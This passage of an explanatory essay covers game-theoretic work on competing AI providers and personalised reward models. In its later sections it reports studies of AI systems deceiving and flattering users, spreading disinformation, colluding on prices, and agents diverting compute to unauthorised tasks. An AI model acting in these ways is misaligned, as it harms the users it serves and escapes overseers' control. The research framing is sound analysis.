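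The whole improvement in accuracy from 64% to 67% came from the shared part. Removing everyone's personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and using 20 bases gave no advantage over one. On PRISM, a second dataset with 1,029 people but far fewer comparisons per person, personal weights again made no reliable difference.

To test whether a faulty method caused this result, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known, conflicting tastes and tried to recover those tastes. On one split of this data, a single set of preferences for all users predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a separate set for each user predicted 91%. Four bases were enough for the best accuracy. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences, though it might miss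 weak ones or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

For the invented users, one base with non-negative weights predicted only 51% of choices, because everyone had to like the same things. Allowing negative weights raised this to 89%. Two bases with non-negative weights did just as well, because the second could be the reverse of the first. Alice can't give a real AI system a negative weight, so if she dislikes what AI 1 promotes, she needs another system that opposes it.

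People may differ more than these results suggest. The best method failed to predict a third of the choices in Community Alignment. Some of those failures may reflect personal values that the method missed, and others people who would choose differently if asked again. People may also choose between chatbot answers mostly for qualities that nearly everyone likes, such as clarity. In the opinion surveys, the choice of weights mattered more when the researchers grouped people by religion or political party.

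Personal weights can reduce accuracy when a company knows little about a user. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted them to a new user's first five comparisons, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared weights alone. Even with 50 comparisons, personal weights did no better than the shared ones.

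## What a blend secures when AI providers compete

Collina and colleagues base their claim that competition can make up for misaligned AI systems on a model of the market as a game.

### The game the providers play

Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model replies at any point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model is one such commitment. Alice learns the rules, perhaps by trying the models out, and plans her questions. The state of the world is then drawn at random. Alice sees some evidence about it, and the AI systems see other evidence, such as medical data that she couldn't read. She talks to them, works out how likely each state is, and acts.

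The providers care about what she does, no matter whose advice she follows. A drug company gains as much when a rival's assistant recommends its drug as when its own assistant does. Economists call this kind of game Bayesian persuasion. An informed party decides in advance what to reveal, to influence someone who interprets it correctly.

The market is in equilibrium when no provider can raise its own expected utility by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. In one good equilibrium, two providers both tell Alice everything they know. Neither can keep her uninformed by withholding information, so neither gains by changing its rule, whatever its objective. There may also be bad equilibria, but the blend limits how bad they can be.

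### Adding up the providers' interests

The aligned rule is the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. We compare any equilibrium with what would happen if one provider switched to the aligned rule, assuming for now that the result would be the same whichever provider switched. E₀ denotes averages in the equilibrium, and E₁ denotes averages after the switch.

1. No provider gains by switching, so E₁[Uᵢ] ≤ E₀[Uᵢ] for every AI system i.
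2. Multiply each inequality by that system's weight in the blend and add them up: w₁E₁[U₁] + … + wₖE₁[Uₖ] ≤ w₁E₀[U₁] + … + wₖE₀[Uₖ].
3. A weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sum. Adding the constant c to both sides therefore gives E₁[blend] ≤ E₀[blend].
4. The blend is never more than ε away from Alice's utility, so E₁[u_A] − ε ≤ E₀[u_A] + ε.

Alice's utility in the equilibrium is therefore at most 2ε below what she would get after the switch. After the switch she could ignore everyone except the provider that switched, so she would do at least as well as with a single aligned provider.

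Step 3 requires each provider to rank lotteries by expected utility. Otherwise, the weighted sum would no longer be the average of anything Alice cares about. The step also requires everyone to average with the same probabilities, so it can fail when their beliefs differ. Neither Alice nor the providers use the weights, which appear only in the proof.

The constant can vary with the state. Suppose AI 1's company earns more in bad flu winters, whatever Alice prescribes. No single constant cancels this bonus, because it applies only in some states. But her prescriptions don't change how common flu is, so the bonus has the same average before and after the switch and drops out of the comparison. A blend with a separate constant for each state would therefore do just as well, and its error is never larger than with a single constant.

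Ravindran and Cui (2020) had already shown, in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, that when persuaders' interests are exactly opposed, most preferences lead them to reveal the state completely. The result of Collina and colleagues requires only that the parts of the providers' objectives that differ from Alice's cancel out, so the providers can still share some interests.

### When it doesn't matter who switches

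The proof assumes that the result is the same whichever provider switches. Without this assumption, the inequalities in step 1 would concern different lotteries, and adding them would imply nothing about Alice.

The assumption holds if an aligned provider could tell Alice enough to identify her best action, because she then takes that action no matter who informed her. A provider can do this if the AI systems share the same evidence and can pass all of it on. But if conversations are too short for that, Alice has to combine the switching provider's advice with what the others are still telling her, and the result may depend on who switched.

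Alice can avoid the problem by using only one provider. Suppose her hospital tests all the assistants and signs a contract with the one that serves her best. If the current contract leaves her worse off than the aligned rule would, any provider that switches to the aligned rule wins the contract. She then uses only that provider, so the result is the same whoever switches, and the 2ε limit follows with no further condition. However, she gives up the chance to combine advice. Her benchmark is also limited to what one aligned assistant could tell her in the same number of messages, which may be less than all the information the AI systems have.

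### From alignment error to unanimity violation

The weights in these two theorems can have any total, so ε is v/2, where v is Alice's largest unanimity violation, and she loses at most v. In the example with four drugs and two assistants, v was 0.05, so under competition she could lose at most a tenth of the difference between the best drug and the worst.

This limit also follows without using weights. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the aligned rule, so every AI system ranks the equilibrium lottery at least as high as the lottery the aligned rule would produce. If Alice prefers the aligned rule's lottery, she disagrees with a unanimous ranking, and by the definition of v, she never does so by more than v.

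This shorter argument covers some people who have no utility function, such as the Alice who wanted to toss a coin for the kidney. She never opposed a ranking that both insurers' assistants shared. If AI 1 proposes giving the kidney to patient 1, AI 2 gains by proposing a toss, which Alice prefers. Once a toss is on offer, AI 1 can't tempt her away from it. No blend matches her values, so Collina and colleagues' theorems don't apply to her, but she still gets the toss. For this to work, she has to compare the providers by the lotteries they lead to and then stick to her plan.

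### A user who makes mistakes

Real users don't always pick the best option. Collina and colleagues therefore also consider an Alice who chooses somewhat at random, with better options more likely. If μₐ is her estimate of the utility of action a, she chooses it with a probability proportional to

e^(λμₐ)

A larger λ makes her more consistent. With λ = 22 and the three original drugs, she picks drug 1 about 90% of the time and loses about 0.01 on average. With n actions, her average loss from inconsistent choices is at most ln(n)/λ.

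In each round, this Alice also simply reports how good she currently thinks each action is, without trying to outwit anyone. Her randomness helps with the proof because a tiny difference in what two providers tell her changes her behaviour only slightly, whereas it might make a user who always takes the top-scoring option switch actions. Roughly correct estimates from an aligned provider are therefore enough.

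To show that conversation produces such estimates, the theorem assumes that Alice's evidence and the AI systems' evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same symptom are usually substitutes. The assumption fails if Alice knows which of two genes a patient has and the AI knows which gene the drug works for. Each alone would put the drug's chance of working at 50%, so they would agree immediately and learn nothing from each other.

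The guarantee is the best possible utility minus three terms: 2ε, ln(n)/λ, and a term for errors in Alice's estimates. The last term shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three actions, under the published formula, it takes more than 10²⁷ rounds to bring the total loss, apart from 2ε, down to 0.15. The formula covers the worst case, and real conversations may do much better, but the theorem gives no practical assurance for a chat of ordinary length.

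### A judge with two advisers

A perfect blend isn't enough if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant after hearing from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, but the judge knows only that two in three defendants are guilty.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
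|---|---|---|---|
| Convict, guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict, innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit, guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit, innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's utility is exactly the sum of the lawyers' utilities. With full information the judge would always decide correctly and get 2.

Now suppose each lawyer plans as if nobody else will speak. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the judge breaks the tie by acquitting. The judge's expected utility is

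2/3 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) + 1/3 × 2 = 5/3

Convicting everyone would also give 5/3, so the advice is worthless to the judge.

This isn't an equilibrium, because a prosecutor who noticed what the defence was doing would gain by telling the truth. Every guilty defendant would then be convicted, raising the prosecutor's expected utility from 2/3 to 4/3 and giving the judge the full 2. Alice's protection therefore depends on providers reacting to one another. If AI companies design their assistants without considering what rivals tell the same user, she could consult all of them and still learn nothing useful.

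### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets in which Alice picks a single provider. They used two invented tables of utilities and one based on film ratings, with five or six providers each. Every provider began by offering the advice that suited it best. Providers that Alice hadn't chosen then took turns making a new offer if they could find one that was better for both themselves and her. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for Alice.

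In the simulations, she never did worse than the theorem allows. She lost exactly 2ε, the theorem's limit, in a few markets, but less in most. Going from one provider to two was usually enough to help her considerably. According to the ICML 2026 version of the paper, competition didn't always help when no blend came close to her values.

The limit is exact for two films in the film table. Alice again scores films by their average rating, while each provider uses the average among fans of one genre. Alice scores *Star Wars* at 0.85 and *The Matrix* at 0.84, but all six groups of fans rate *The Matrix* at least as high as *Star Wars*. In a market with only these two films, every provider could recommend *The Matrix* and none would gain by switching. Alice would lose 0.01, which equals the unanimity violation.

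Alice often does better than the theorem guarantees, because the proof uses only one of the switches that providers could make. Suppose that in the earlier choice between three sponsored drugs and physiotherapy, physiotherapy still has a benefit of 0.55 but every drug now has a benefit of 0.5. With the same bonus of 0.3 for the sponsor's drug, all three assistants score a randomly chosen drug at 0.6, so v is 0.05. This equals the difference between Alice's best and worst options, so the theorem gives her no guarantee here.

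But suppose Alice has chosen AI 1, which always recommends drug 1. AI 2 can offer drug 2 with a small chance of physiotherapy instead. Alice slightly prefers this offer, and AI 2's score rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.8. AI 3 can then outbid AI 2 with a slightly larger chance of physiotherapy. The bidding stops only when one of the AIs offers Alice physiotherapy for certain.

Competition removes the bias here because each company favours a different drug. If all the providers wanted the same thing, none would have a reason to start competing. In the earlier example of the flawed treatment plan, every assistant favoured reassurance, so all of them could keep reassuring Alice and she would lose the full 0.2. A bias that every provider shares is therefore more dangerous to her than an equally large violation from rival interests.

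### One model for everyone

An AI company serves millions of users with different values. In February 2026, Collina and colleagues extended the model to many users, each of whom picks one provider. They compared personalised models, which can treat each user differently, with anonymous models that follow the same rule for everybody.

The guarantee still holds when models are personalised. If each provider's objective splits into separate parts for separate users, and a blend of the parts that concern Alice matches her values to within ε, she loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium. The original proof works for each user separately because a provider can offer her a better rule without changing what it tells anyone else. If the objectives split only approximately, there is a further loss, which is larger when the providers in her blend care little about her. Only some of the providers have to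 meet the condition, and new users with different values don't weaken the guarantee for existing ones.

An anonymous model can leave everyone uninformed. Here is a version of the paper's example with a story added. Alice and Ben run rival clinics, and each has a patient with the same disease, which is equally likely to be any of 20. Each doctor scores the right treatment at 1, no treatment at 0.1 and a wrong treatment at 0. A guess is worth only 0.05, so without advice both do nothing. Both AI systems know the disease, and their providers have stakes in the clinics:

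- AI 1 scores 1/3 if Alice treats correctly, plus 2/3 if Ben does nothing.
- AI 2 scores 1/3 if Ben treats correctly, plus 2/3 if Alice does nothing.

Each doctor's utility can be written exactly as a weighted blend of the AIs' interests. If we scale both interests from 0 to 1, Alice's utility equals AI 1's interest in her treating correctly plus a tenth of AI 2's interest in her doing nothing.

If neither model gives useful information, both doctors do nothing and each AI system gets 2/3. Suppose AI 1 starts to reveal the disease. Alice and Ben see the same model and react the same way, so AI 1 gains at most 1/3 from Alice and loses 2/3 from Ben. Neither system gains by revealing the disease, so both doctors get 0.1 when they could have had 1.

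With personalised models, AI 1 would inform Alice and say nothing to Ben, and AI 2 would do the reverse. Both doctors would learn the disease, and each AI system would get 1/3, less than it got from silence. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete their profits away.

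Anonymous models can still serve everyone if a stronger condition holds: each provider's own objective must be close to a weighted sum of its users' utilities. If a provider can reveal everything it knows, doing so helps every user and therefore the provider. But the limit on a user's loss becomes 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any provider gives that user. In survey data divided by political ideology, the best single model left 1/λ at about 7 for the group it covered worst, so an error of ε = 0.05 would allow a loss of up to 0.7. Coverage was much better with three models.

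This guarantee is also fragile. In another of the paper's examples, a single provider shares its only user's preferences and tells her everything, which gives her a utility of 1. A second user then arrives, and the provider wants him to do nothing. The provider now does best by telling neither of them anything, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3.

The results favour personalisation, but each user must be able to judge the rules that providers offer her in particular. She can't rely on reviews by other people, who may be using quite different versions of the same assistant.

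### What providers know and when they can commit

In the original model, all the AI systems have the same evidence. The follow-up paper lets their evidence differ, but compares Alice's result only with what an aligned provider could do using evidence that all the relevant providers share. If each drug company alone knows how well its own drug works, the shared evidence and the guarantee may both be worth very little. Each company might even lose by publishing its results alone, though all would gain if they all published. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition can either increase or reduce what people learn, depending on which information each party can reveal.

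Commitment is easier to defend, because training a model is expensive and its parameters stay fixed after release. But after a hospital has signed a contract, a provider can still replace the model or change its instructions. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model will fit less well as AI agents start to remember past sessions and adapt over time. They suggest that theories of "cheap talk", in which neither side can commit in advance, may then be more relevant.

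They also describe their analysis as highly stylised and point out that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games of this kind. Real providers may never reach one, and the theorems don't cover Alice's utility while some provider could still gain by changing its model.

### Can users tell which advice is good?

The guarantee also depends on Alice rewarding the provider that serves her best. If she can't tell, the providers compete for something else.

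El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training one model to sell products raised its sales by 6.3%. It also raised the model's rate of deceptive marketing by 14.0%, a small absolute change from 2.3% of sales pitches to 2.6%, even though the model was instructed to be truthful. The largest effect was on social media, where one model's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but the other model's rate fell. Human participants who compared sales pitches chose the trained model's version 56% of the time.

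These audiences saw only the messages and could not find out whether the product was good. Alice in the theorem knows how each assistant behaves and what results from following it. A hospital that tracks its patients' recovery is closer to her position than a shopper who reads two advertisements.

Flattery is a harder case, because a user may enjoy it even after long experience. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices in tasks such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to flatter more. By contrast with Cheng's results, people found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.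 The ordinary chatbot also favoured people's initial leanings in its arguments, but talking to it moved their choices away from those leanings on average.

The two results may be compatible. The chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study gave opinions on people's own conduct in personal conflicts, where criticism hurts more than it does in a forecasting task. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. If so, competition would neither increase flattery nor remove it.

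Alice might let an AI agent choose for her, but providers can exploit an agent's weaknesses too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a model in which online platforms and sellers each pursue their own profit and, without communicating, end up jointly exploiting the weaknesses of AI shopping agents, such as sensitivity to where a product appears in a list. Aligning the agent better with the consumer reduced the harm only modestly, since an agent can have the right objective and still be easy to mislead.

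### Collusion

In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its rule alone, but several providers could still agree to change their rules together, or learn over time not to compete for each other's business.

A cartel can do Alice only limited harm when she is the only user and picks one provider. Suppose the same providers compete for her every month. Any of them can break a cartel by offering the aligned rule, which Alice will choose because no other rule serves her better. Ties aside, a provider will therefore leave any cartel that gives it less on average than the aligned rule would. So if a cartel lasts, its results score at least as high as the aligned rule's on every AI system's objective. Alice then loses at most v, or nothing if the blend is perfect.

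But a cartel can take all of v. In the physiotherapy example, the three companies could agree to recommend a random drug, which gives each of them 0.6 instead of the 0.55 they would get by competing. Alice would then lose the 0.05 she gains from competition.

Payments between companies would make things worse for Alice. If a change in her prescriptions earned one company a lot and cost another a little, the first could compensate the second, even if the change was bad for her. The proof doesn't account for such payments because the providers' utilities depend only on her action and the state. A merger would have the same effect, since the merged company would weigh its two products by their earnings rather than their value to Alice.

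With several users, providers can trade favours without paying each other. AI 1 and AI 2 each do better if they keep Alice and Ben uninformed than if they inform them both, even with personalised models. In a single round, each AI gains by informing its own clinic. Over many rounds, each AI might stay silent as long as the other does, and a perfect blend for each doctor wouldn't prevent this.

Evidence on whether AI systems collude comes mostly from simulated sellers, not advisers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that language models are less successful at keeping prices high when they differ in patience, data or algorithms, and when there are more of them. The variety that makes a good blend more likely might therefore also make collusion harder. But *Institutional AI* (2026), which had models compete by choosing how much to produce, found no reliable reduction in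 collusion when the models came from different providers. Published rules with penalties did reduce it. A regulator who wants Alice to benefit from competition shouldn't assume that having a variety of providers is enough to keep them competing.

### Harm to other people

Alice's guarantee protects only Alice. If an action harms a third party but benefits her and all the providers, competition will help her take it.

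Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to unauthorised tasks. Pinter cites the work on competing advisers as a related approach but studies prices instead of conversations. When agents divert more, the remaining useful work becomes more valuable, which gives them a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every company at once. That risk makes honest work less rewarding for the agents, and each company ignores its own contribution to it. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion, though their adverse scenarios allowed much larger losses.
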